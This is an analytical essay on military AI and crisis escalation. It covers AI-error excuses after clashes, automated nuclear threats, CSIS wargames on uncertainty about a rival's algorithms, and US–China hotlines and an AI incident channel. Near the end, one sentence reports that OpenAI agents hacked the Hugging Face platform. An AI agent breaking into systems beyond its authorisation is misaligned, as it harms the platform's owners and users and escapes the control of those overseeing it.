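After an unintended clash, a government could say that its AI made a mistake. If the other side accepts this, neither leader has to treat the clash as the other's decision. But a government that attacked on purpose would want to say the same thing, and it would lose nothing by saying it (*c* is zero in the model). The other side therefore cannot tell from the claim alone whether the government is honest.

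In March 2022, in an incident that did not involve AI, an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction and expressed regret. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. In August India dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures, changing its explanation from technical malfunction to human error. The first explanation may have helped to keep things calm, but the change gave Pakistan a reason to be more sceptical of India's explanation next time.

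An explanation is much harder to accept after people have died. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and Washington called it an accident. Many in Tehran thought it was deliberate, and some historians believe this view helped persuade Iran to accept a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later. An accident can therefore act as an unintended signal. Washington also could not have blamed the computer. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

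Research on blame outside the military is mixed. RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* found evidence that the American public judged algorithms more harshly than people for identical employment decisions. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* found the opposite for discrimination, and suggested that people see an algorithm as less motivated by prejudice. This could matter for a military accident, since learning that a machine was responsible may calm a victim who is most angry about malice but will not calm one who is most angry about carelessness.

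*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated a task that ended up harming others escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated it to a machine rather than to another person. If governments reacted the same way, a state that wanted to probe its rival's defences would have a reason to send autonomous systems and call any clash a malfunction.

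That excuse would quickly become less believable. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is deliberately probing. Apparent accidents happen in half of all months if the rival is probing, and in 5 per cent of months if it is not. After an accident this month, the chance of deliberate probing rises to 53 per cent, and after another next month it rises to 92 per cent.

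If national security experts want to punish an AI accident more than a human one, as the results suggest, a government whose AI did cause an accident may prefer to blame a human operator. Its rival would then interpret the next incident with a false belief about what caused the last one.

A government can make its explanation more believable by giving something up to support it. It could ground every system of the type that failed, pay compensation or let the other side examine the records. Grounding is especially informative because it hurts a state more if it was planning further attacks with those systems. Records from an AI system could be more detailed than an officer's memory, but the state that owns them can edit them or may refuse to share them because they would show its rival how the system works.

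Blaming an AI error is therefore a plausible way to avoid escalation after a single event with no deaths, if the government responsible gives something up to support its account. Otherwise the claim is mostly an excuse, though the other side may still accept it in public if its leaders were looking for a reason not to retaliate.

### Putting a threat in a machine's hands

Some theorists think a state could use automation itself as a signal. A leader who handed a nuclear launch decision to a computer would remove the person who might decide against launching, which in Fearon's terms ties the leader's hands. Schelling compared such commitments to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

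Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automated nuclear threats would impress the people threatened. British respondents read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. In some cases Putin kept the decision to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

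Schwartz and Horowitz ran the study on 800 members of the public in September 2023. They repeated it with about 1,060 others in February 2024, after removing a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024 they gave this milder version to 117 members of the British Parliament, who each saw both kinds of nuclear threat.

Explicit threats of either kind had the clearest effect. In the first study, the share of the public who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line was 35 per cent after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. But explicit threats also made people see Russia as more dangerous and want higher military spending, which would hurt Russia later.

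In the first study, automating the threat also raised the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, compared with a threat that Putin would carry out himself. With automation, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent without it. In the second study, the automated threat was again more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was not statistically significant.

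The members of Parliament were harder to impress.

| Threat | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Opposition to crossing it (7-point scale) | Chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 34.3% | 2.5 | Not reported |
| Explicit, Putin decides | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Explicit, automated | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to how likely the politicians thought nuclear use was, but it reduced their support for crossing the line by about 9 percentage points, or roughly ten people in a sample of this size. In theory, automation works by making the threat more credible, so if the effect is real, it seems to have worked in some other way among the people closest to real decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that an unprecedented machine threat would make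 backing down easier to justify.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give a bolder summary of their study in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for War on the Rocks. They write of the study as a whole that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This fairly describes the first public sample, but it leaves out that the politicians did not find automated threats more credible, which the original paper acknowledges limits the incentive to automate.

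### Why automation may be a poor commitment

A threat works by making it safer to obey than to defy. An automated launch system makes defiance more dangerous, but it may also fire by mistake at a country that has obeyed. In the first public study, automation added about 12 points to the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line, and about 13 points to the perceived chance of accidental use if NATO stayed behind it. On average, respondents therefore saw automation as giving NATO no more reason to obey. The politicians' answers show the same pattern. The gap between the two risks was 12 points when Putin decided and 11 when the machine did.

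Schwartz and Horowitz reply that fear of an accident may itself persuade the target to back down, since nuclear brinkmanship relies on shared risk. That would make sense if NATO's backing down led Russia to switch the system off, but in their scenario NATO could obey the warning and still face a running system.

The danger would grow with time. If an automated system had a 1 per cent chance each day of mistaking something harmless for a NATO attack, it would have a 26 per cent chance of doing so within a month. At 0.1 per cent a day, the monthly chance would be about 3 per cent. Russia would also suffer the consequences of a mistaken launch, so its leaders have good reason either to avoid building such a system or to install a secret override.

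If Russia kept a secret way to override the system, its threat would no longer be automatic, and the target would have to suspect that it had kept one. Nobody outside Russia could see whether the code contained an exception, whereas a driver in a game of chicken can see the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window. The experiment removed this doubt by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such uncertainty could weaken the threat, and the uncertainty would probably be considerable in a real crisis.

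The Soviet Perimeter system is a limited precedent because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation after an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that experts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Moscow also kept it secret during the Cold War, so it could not have served as a signal to Washington.

According to the same article, a state confident in its ability to retaliate has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI, while a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more. If so, automation would appeal most to governments with small or vulnerable arsenals, and those governments may also have less money and data for testing it.

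Two states could also automate at the same time. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, calls this kind of contest a "dangerous algorithmic game of chicken". In chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel wins only if the other driver sees this and can still turn. If both governments automate before either learns that the other has, neither leader can back down, and a single false detection could start the war that both threats were meant to prevent.

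## Uncertainty about a rival's algorithms

A government that automates a threat has to convince its rival that the system is switched on, but governments keep most of their other military AI secret. A rival usually knows that this software exists but not how good it is or which decisions it informs. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes crisis games that the institute ran in early 2023 to test whether this uncertainty changes what people do.

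### How the games worked

The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They all played Green State, whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The countries were fictional so that players would be less likely to rely on their opinions of China or the United States.

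CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and put them in separate rooms, each with a facilitator. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the same military balance and the same goal of deterring Purple from attacking Orange while avoiding a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The uninformed group knew that Purple had AI but not how its government and armed forces used it.

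The players did not know that the organisers had scripted all of Purple's moves. In the first round, a crisis broke out between Purple and Orange, and each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six options of each type (diplomatic, informational, economic and military), graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were.

In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Twenty got through, killing four Green military advisers and up to 20 Orange personnel. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's battle network it should affect. In the third round, Purple launched conventional strikes across the region. It hit Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, bomber airfields and submarine ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green carried out more strikes. Players again chose a military response.

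Players also rated the danger of their own choices on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large-scale nuclear attack on civilians).

### What differed between the groups

The two groups did not differ significantly on most measures. No player in either group relied on a single kind of pressure, such as military force alone, and average escalation in the first round was similar. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's network they targeted or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. After the second round, both expected limited conventional retaliation, and after the third, both saw a greater risk of conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces.

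The groups did differ in three other ways.

| | Informed group | Uninformed group |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest signals in round one (level 1) | 10 choices | 4 choices |
| Mid-level probing in round one (level 3) | 14 choices (36%) | 23 choices (60%) |
| Response to the round-three strikes | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack |

CSIS reports the round-three difference as statistically significant and describes the other two only as an apparent pattern. By round three, players in both rooms believed they were at war. The informed group said it was signalling to Purple's leaders and their algorithms, and wanted to leave Purple a way out. The uninformed group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that a harder blow would make up for what it did not know.

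### Why uncertainty could lead to probing

Informed players expected Purple's battle network to pick up weak signals, so they could begin with gentle ones. Uninformed players used stronger actions to test what Purple could do and how determined it was.

A variation on the earlier signalling model shows why this makes sense. Suppose Green gains 10 if Purple notices a signal and backs down. Sending a weak signal reduces Green's payoff by 1, and Purple notices it 90 per cent of the time if its software is good but only 20 per cent if it is poor. Sending a mid-level signal reduces Green's payoff by 3, and Purple notices it 90 per cent of the time with either kind of software.

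| What Green believes about Purple's software | Expected net gain from a weak signal | Expected net gain from a mid-level signal |
|---|---|---|
| It is good | 8 | 6 |
| It is poor | 1 | 6 |
| Each is equally likely | 4.5 | 6 |

Green should send the weak signal only if it is more than 71 per cent sure that Purple's software is good. Uncertainty can therefore make Green act more forcefully without making it more hostile. But Green would also choose the stronger signal if it knew that Purple's software was poor. The games did not include that case, because the informed group learned that the two sides' AI was roughly balanced. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have arisen because the informed group was reassured that the sides were evenly matched.

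Learning that a rival is well ahead could be worse than not knowing. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) quotes James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, who worries about a war over Taiwan in which the United States uses AI much better than China does. If this let the United States win quickly, China would feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

A state can also probe a rival to test its software. Green might send ships towards Purple's coast and time the reaction to judge how fast Purple's software works. But Purple may mistake the ships for the start of an attack, or deliberately react slowly to hide what its software can do. CSIS suggests that testing a rival to reduce uncertainty could be a new cause of inadvertent escalation. This is plausible but not specific to AI, since Green might have probed just as much if it had been unsure about Purple's submarines.

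### Diplomacy, and surveillance that software might misread

The informed group saw the crisis mainly as a contest between human leaders. Its members agreed on using diplomacy, but some wanted a public call for de-escalation, while others preferred to warn Purple's elites privately through third parties or influence campaigns.

The uninformed group wanted more diplomatic contact, both direct and indirect, because it could not judge how Purple's software would interpret Green's actions. Its members thought the crisis would be more stable if each side understood the other's AI.

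Both groups also wanted more surveillance. Informed players wanted early warning of Purple's next deployments, and uninformed players also wanted to find out how Purple was using AI. The informed group recognised that Purple's warning software might misclassify extra surveillance as preparation for an attack, but they expected direct talks to reduce this danger. They also thought that software trained on past events would rarely predict war, because wars are rare and surveillance flights are common. However, how often such software predicts war depends on the mix of cases in its training data, as with other warning models.

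Uninformed players worried instead that if Purple detected more Green sensors, its leaders might feel they had to send forces of their own to avoid seeming to fall behind. The players decided the information was worth this risk. To offset it, they proposed third-party mediation and moved ships and aircraft away from Purple.

The players had described a security dilemma, a situation in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave its rival feeling less safe. CSIS nonetheless treats their reasoning as evidence against the claim that AI creates such a dilemma. It is encouraging that the players noticed the problem and tried to soften it, but whether their remedy would have worked is unknown, because Purple was going to escalate whatever they did.

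### Attacks on the layers of a battle network

In the games, Purple's battle network had five layers: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making and effectors (mainly weapons). The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of targets, but their discussions showed different reasoning.

Informed players were drawn to the decision layer. They hoped that an attack there would slow the crisis, give people time to respond and keep Purple from retaliating at machine speed. One idea was to feed false information to the software that helps Purple's leaders analyse a crisis. They were more wary of the processing layer, because large data centres often share sites with energy and telecommunications facilities. A strike on one could kill civilians and look like an attack on Purple's society. (CSIS is inconsistent here, since it also lists the processing layer among this group's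 preferred targets.)

Uninformed players preferred to attack the weapons. Destroying a missile launcher reduces Purple's ability to retaliate no matter how good its software is. They favoured a physical strike over a cyberattack because Green could carry it out quickly, everyone could see it and its targets could be limited.

Some players warned against cutting Purple's communications because its models would then give advice based on old data. If an attack cut off Purple's data for six hours, the map Purple uses might still show a Green destroyer at its last known position. At 18 knots, the ship could be 200 kilometres away by then, and Purple's planners might think it was still close enough to attack.

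Deceiving the decision software is also risky. The informed players wanted to slow Purple down, but Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, warns in Keating's article that false data could push leaders into a quick decision based on bad intelligence. Either could happen, depending on what the false data show and whether Purple discovers the deception. If Purple's leaders learn that someone has tampered with their software, they may stop believing its reassuring reports too.

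The informed group's plans also conflicted. In the third round, it wanted Purple's leaders and algorithms to recognise that Green's strikes were limited. An earlier attack on the decision layer would have made this less likely. A state that may later need to show restraint has good reason not to disrupt the software its rival would use to recognise that restraint.

The greatest danger is that an attack on a battle network also blinds a rival's nuclear command. Its leaders might fear that they were about to lose the ability to retaliate, or they might have a system like the Soviet Perimeter that could launch nuclear weapons in their place. CSIS therefore recommends that nuclear-armed rivals negotiate rules about attacks on the processing and decision layers of these networks.

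### How much 29 players can show

The games do not support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, because both groups faced a rival with AI. If AI made both groups more aggressive, or calmer, comparing them would not reveal it. The organisers acknowledge that future games should include a rival without AI, more players, and more participants from outside the United States.

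The null results are also weak evidence that knowledge of a rival's AI makes no difference. With 14 players in one group and 15 in the other, a standard test reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more. If the players' ratings of nuclear risk had a standard deviation of one point, the groups would have had to differ by about a full step on the scale, such as from expecting a limited conventional clash to expecting conventional strikes on nuclear forces. The test would miss a difference half that size about three times out of four.

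The first-round differences are less reliable than they look, because about ten choices, roughly three players' worth, are missing from the comparison. If 14 choices were 36 per cent of the informed group's total, that group made about 39 choices, and by the same calculation the uninformed group made about 38. That is about 77 in all, but 29 players with three choices each should have made 87.

The remaining choices were not independent. One cautious player could make three cautious choices, and players in the same room heard the same arguments. With two exercises and two rooms in each, there may have been only four separate discussions. If the choices had been independent, a gap as large as the one between 36 and 60 per cent would have occurred by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and a gap as large as the one between ten weak signals and four about 9 per cent of the time.

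It is also unclear whether informed players were less escalatory overall. They made more of the weakest choices and fewer at level 3, but the average level was similar in both groups. If the averages were equal, the informed group's other choices must have been more escalatory than the uninformed group's. Knowing about Purple's AI may have made players' choices more varied without making them milder on average.

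The stronger response in round three is the best evidence that uncertainty matters, but it was the only significant result among about six tests. If the intelligence estimate had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

Scripting Purple's moves had the advantage that players in both rooms responded to the same events, but it also meant that neither restraint nor probing could change what Purple did. *Wargames as Data* (2023) similarly criticizes another one-sided game because players' actions had few of the consequences they would have in a real crisis. The 2023 games can therefore suggest when people probe, but not whether probing leads to war.

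### Other games with human players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a study using a much larger wargame, found that too much confidence can be more dangerous than uncertainty. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. Some teams had a secret way to attack the rival's nuclear command network, some learned that their own network was vulnerable, some had both and some had neither. Each condition had about 29 teams, roughly the number of individual players in the 2023 AI games.

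The riskiest behaviour came from overconfidence among teams that could attack the rival's network, which encouraged them to put nuclear forces on alert and plan aggressive campaigns against the rival's arsenal. Teams that feared for their own network did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but their vulnerability encouraged them to give launch authority to lower-level commanders or automated systems, which raises the risk of an accidental launch.

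This seems to contradict the AI games, in which players who knew less struck harder, but the two kinds of knowledge were different. Informed players in the AI games learned how capable their rival was, while some of Schneider and colleagues' teams learned how to disable a rival's system. In practice, the same spying may reveal both. CSIS wants intelligence agencies to map how rivals use AI at every level of command, and a map detailed enough to reassure a government could also show it where to attack. Schneider and colleagues' game concerned cyberattacks, so applying its result to AI is an inference, but it had a much larger sample than the AI games and included a control group.

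Jacquelyn Schneider also directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution that has run several games about AI. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes one played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The researchers also had language models play it. The teams advised the American president in a crisis near Taiwan, where small Chinese militia vessels faced a US carrier group. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy of a new American AI weapon and how well its crew had trained with it.

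Neither had a detectable effect on the human teams' choices. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The teams then learned whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo, and this did affect their choices. The experts apparently cared more about the rival's conduct than about the quality of their own software, although 48 teams are too few to rule out moderate effects.

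The study also found that 94 per cent of human teams that acted aggressively in the first move also did so in the second, compared with 65 per cent of those that began with de-escalation. If groups differ this much in temperament, a few hawkish players in one room could have produced the stronger round-three response in the AI games, even if the intelligence estimate had no effect.

Keating played a Chinese military leader in a Hoover game in the autumn of 2025. His group had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of Chinese ships. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group required a human order before the system could fire, and kept this rule as the crisis worsened. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel, which brought the two countries close to war.

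The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence of how often a real system would fail. The players were Washington staffers and China specialists, so actual Chinese commanders might choose differently. But the scenario illustrates a danger of not knowing how a rival uses its AI. American leaders would see that a Chinese weapon had killed Americans, but might not be able to tell that Beijing had tried to keep a person in control.

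None of these games compared a crisis with AI to the same crisis without it. Neither did RAND's 2020 game or the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), a scenario exercise on nuclear command with more than 60 officials and experts. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) argues for simpler games that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, varying a single feature such as whether leaders have AI decision support.

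To test the conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, researchers would need at least one group of players whose rival has no AI. They could add three groups told that their rival's AI is behind, level with or ahead of their own, and one group that doesn't know how the two compare. If players made their choices separately, about 64 per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. The five groups would need about 320 players, fewer than Schneider and her colleagues recruited for their cyber game.

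## Hotlines, incident channels and confidence-building measures

In the CSIS crisis games, players who knew little about a rival's AI wanted more direct contact with the rival's government. Such contact does little good unless a message reaches someone with authority to act, has a verifiable sender, makes a claim the other side can check, and gets an answer.

### The Moscow link

In October 1962 Khrushchev's first offer to settle the Cuban crisis took about twelve hours to get from Moscow to Kennedy. Two days later he had his acceptance of the final terms read out on the radio to save time. In August 1963 the two governments opened a direct link. It used a pair of teleprinters, although films usually show a red telephone. The governments chose text because it gives translators time and leaves a record. Each government wrote in its own language and encrypted its messages with keys delivered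 through its embassy. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so they would soon notice a broken line.

On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast, and a US carrier launched aircraft towards the ship. Soviet leaders, who backed Egypt, could have thought the United States was joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to tell the Soviet premier that the aircraft were going only to investigate. The premier replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow had some way to check what the aircraft did.

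A government can also receive a warning but fail to pass it to the people who need it. Norway told Russia about its research rocket weeks before the 1995 launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews who took the rocket for a possible missile.

### Calls that nobody answered

China and the United States have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but American officials have often failed to get through in a crisis. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided, the US ambassador spent hours trying to get someone to return his calls. In February 2023, after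 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Chinese officials may leave hotline calls unanswered because of how their government makes decisions. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who argues that no Chinese official wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Better communications equipment would not remove that delay. Officials can also stay silent deliberately, to show anger or to avoid making an American operation safer.

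A partial remedy would be to acknowledge a message before answering it. If each government authorised its duty officers to reply "received, and passed to the following office", they could do so without waiting for a political decision, and the caller would at least know that someone had read the message. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* would have been useful even if the Soviet premier had only acknowledged it.

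### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as one way to support the wider relationship, while the Americans treated them as a specialised way to manage risk.

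In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Washington had sought such a statement for a couple of years. He considers it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The sentence covers only the decision itself, while the American promise to keep a human in the loop also covers the warnings and briefings that inform it.

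The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to how Washington had staffed the talks. The two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI, which Xiao (2026) finds remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

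Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start AI talks again. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed the talks within the two countries' trade consultations. After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments published separate texts on 25 and 26 September, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents side by side.

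| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference matters only if somebody relies on it later. For example, an official who did not want to report a mistake by a ten-year-old ship classifier could argue that the classifier, though plainly AI, is not super intelligence.

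In the same week, China and the US agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the Chinese announcement gave few details.

### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange. Trump and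 Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI. If that conversation counts, the exchange happened on time, but nothing public shows that officials held a separate session.

Accounts of what the leaders agreed differ. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent went further, describing an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). That account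 mentions neither an agreement on military decisions nor the incident channel.

The September incident channel meets Vaddi's standard of matching sentences for a shared commitment, but the November understanding on military decisions does not yet. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even if confirmed by Beijing, Bessent's wording would have allowed the American operation against the Chinese cargo ship that spring, because people made every decision in it.

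Nothing official links the channel to the cargo-ship report. Bessent announced his proposal two days after CNN published its story on 18 September, which suggests a link, but the leaders had already agreed in May to talk about AI, and Reuters had reported experts' proposals for an AI hotline the day before CNN's story. Bessent justified the channel in general terms, as a move towards more transparency between the two leading AI powers. He described incidents involving a government's models, which fits a model breaking into a computer network better than an analyst believing a chatbot. OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and an event like that may have mattered more to the negotiators than the cargo-ship report.

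| What a channel needs | Moscow link | US–China AI incident channel, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority | Terminals that served both leaders | Neither side has said who will staff it |
| Proof of the sender | Encryption, with keys delivered through embassies | Nothing published |
| A claim the other side can check | Free text, often about visible forces | No public definition of an incident |
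| An answer | Hourly tests and, in 1967, replies from leaders | No public rule on what follows an alert |

### A misidentified ship

Suppose American data-fusion software wrongly matches a Chinese freighter to the track of a ship suspected of carrying missiles. An analyst uses a language model to write up the match, and a commander sends a frigate and an armed helicopter to stop the freighter. After 40 minutes another analyst finds that the tracks belong to different ships, and the commander recalls the helicopter. By then the freighter's captain has reported the helicopter, and a Chinese destroyer is approaching at speed.

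The frigate's captain should speak first, by ordinary ship-to-ship radio, because the people on the destroyer could open fire soonest. The American military should then call Beijing over the defence line. The AI channel is a poor choice for this call because it grew out of talks led by the Treasury, whose officials would first have to find out what the helicopter was doing. It would be more useful the next day, for explaining how the software made the match and what the Americans had changed.

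The Americans can disclose the time and place, the fact that they confused two ships, the order to withdraw and the hour of their next message without giving away secrets. They will not want to say why they suspected the other ship, because that could expose an agent or an intercept. They will also not want to explain exactly what caused the software's error, because a smuggler could cause the same error deliberately.

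It is harder to decide whether to mention the software at all. The American security experts surveyed by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg thought an accident deserved more retaliation when it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon. That gives a government a reason to say only "we made an error". But if journalists later report that a chatbot was involved, Beijing will trust the next call less. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes three categories for a military AI hotline: "accidental", "unauthorised" and "still under investigation". The last may be the most honest description in the first hour.

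Beijing may not believe any of this. Suppose it starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that the Americans were deliberately harassing the freighter. A government that had made an honest mistake would call and explain 80 per cent of the time, but one that was harassing ships would give the same excuse 60 per cent of the time, so the call lowers Beijing's suspicion only to 24 per cent. Now suppose the helicopter leaves within ten minutes of the call, which 90 per cent of honest callers would arrange but only 20 per cent of dishonest ones. The suspicion falls to about 7 per cent. The withdrawal reassures Beijing much more than the call, which helps mainly by telling Beijing what to look for.

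The United States said it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it had an outdated address. This was apparently true, but many people in China did not believe that the world's best-equipped air force could make such a mistake. An American official who calls Beijing to explain that software mixed up two ships may sound just as implausible to a Chinese official who has read about how good American AI is. China's own software may also have labelled the helicopter's approach as an attack, and the caller would then have to contradict what officials in Beijing see on their screens.

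### Forged voices and machine-written messages

In November 2008, while gunmen were still fighting Indian forces in Mumbai, Pakistan's president took a call from a man who claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert before diplomats established that the call was a hoax. The caller succeeded without AI because the president's staff put him through without checking his identity. Voice cloning makes such impersonation easier. In 2025, someone used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact at least three foreign ministers.

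An official channel can defend fairly well against impersonation. Encrypted text with keys exchanged in advance is hard to forge, and a recipient who doubts a voice call can hang up and ring back on a known number. Authentication proves which terminal sent a message, but it can't show that the message is true or that the sending state's leader approved it.

Forged material outside the channel is harder to deal with. A fake video of a general announcing an attack could spread before anyone checked with the general. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put out a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. It was crude, his government had warned people to expect something like it, and he quickly answered with a video of his own. The incident channel is the obvious place to deny a fake to a rival government. But a government can also deny a genuine recording, and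 this becomes easier as fakes improve. Digital signatures let a ministry show that a video is its own, but they do not help with a leaked recording, which nobody would have signed.

AI can also alter messages from honest senders. The Moscow link left translation to the recipient, which machine translation now makes much faster, but this speed is risky when the exact shade of a word matters. After the 2001 collision, the United States wrote that it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and that the damaged plane had landed without clearance. Chinese officials translated this in words closer to an apology than the Americans intended, and each government could then present the letter at home as it liked. A machine translator that always chose the most literal phrase might have spoiled the settlement, and in a different crisis, one that turned "regret" into "apologise" might commit a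 government to something it had refused to say.

Staff can check a machine translation of a message by having a different model translate it back into the original language and a person compare the result with the original. This catches plain errors but works less well on deliberate ambiguity, which both models may remove. The leader should therefore see the original beside the translation, with disputed words marked.

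Drafting messages with a language model can also hide who is speaking. Kennedy's advisers thought Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 was so rambling and emotional that he must have written it himself, and they contrasted it with the stiffer letter that arrived the next day. In Jervis's terms, the style was an index of who was speaking. That evidence disappears if a model polishes every message. Worse, staff can ask the model for a letter that sounds as though a worried leader wrote it personally.

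### What the experts propose

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from measures that limit the harm if one happens. A hotline belongs mostly to the second group. AsiaOne reports a preventive proposal from Melanie Sisson of Brookings, under which only humans could authorise AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants both kinds of measure. Besides the hotline, he would bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries mean the same degree of autonomy by the term.

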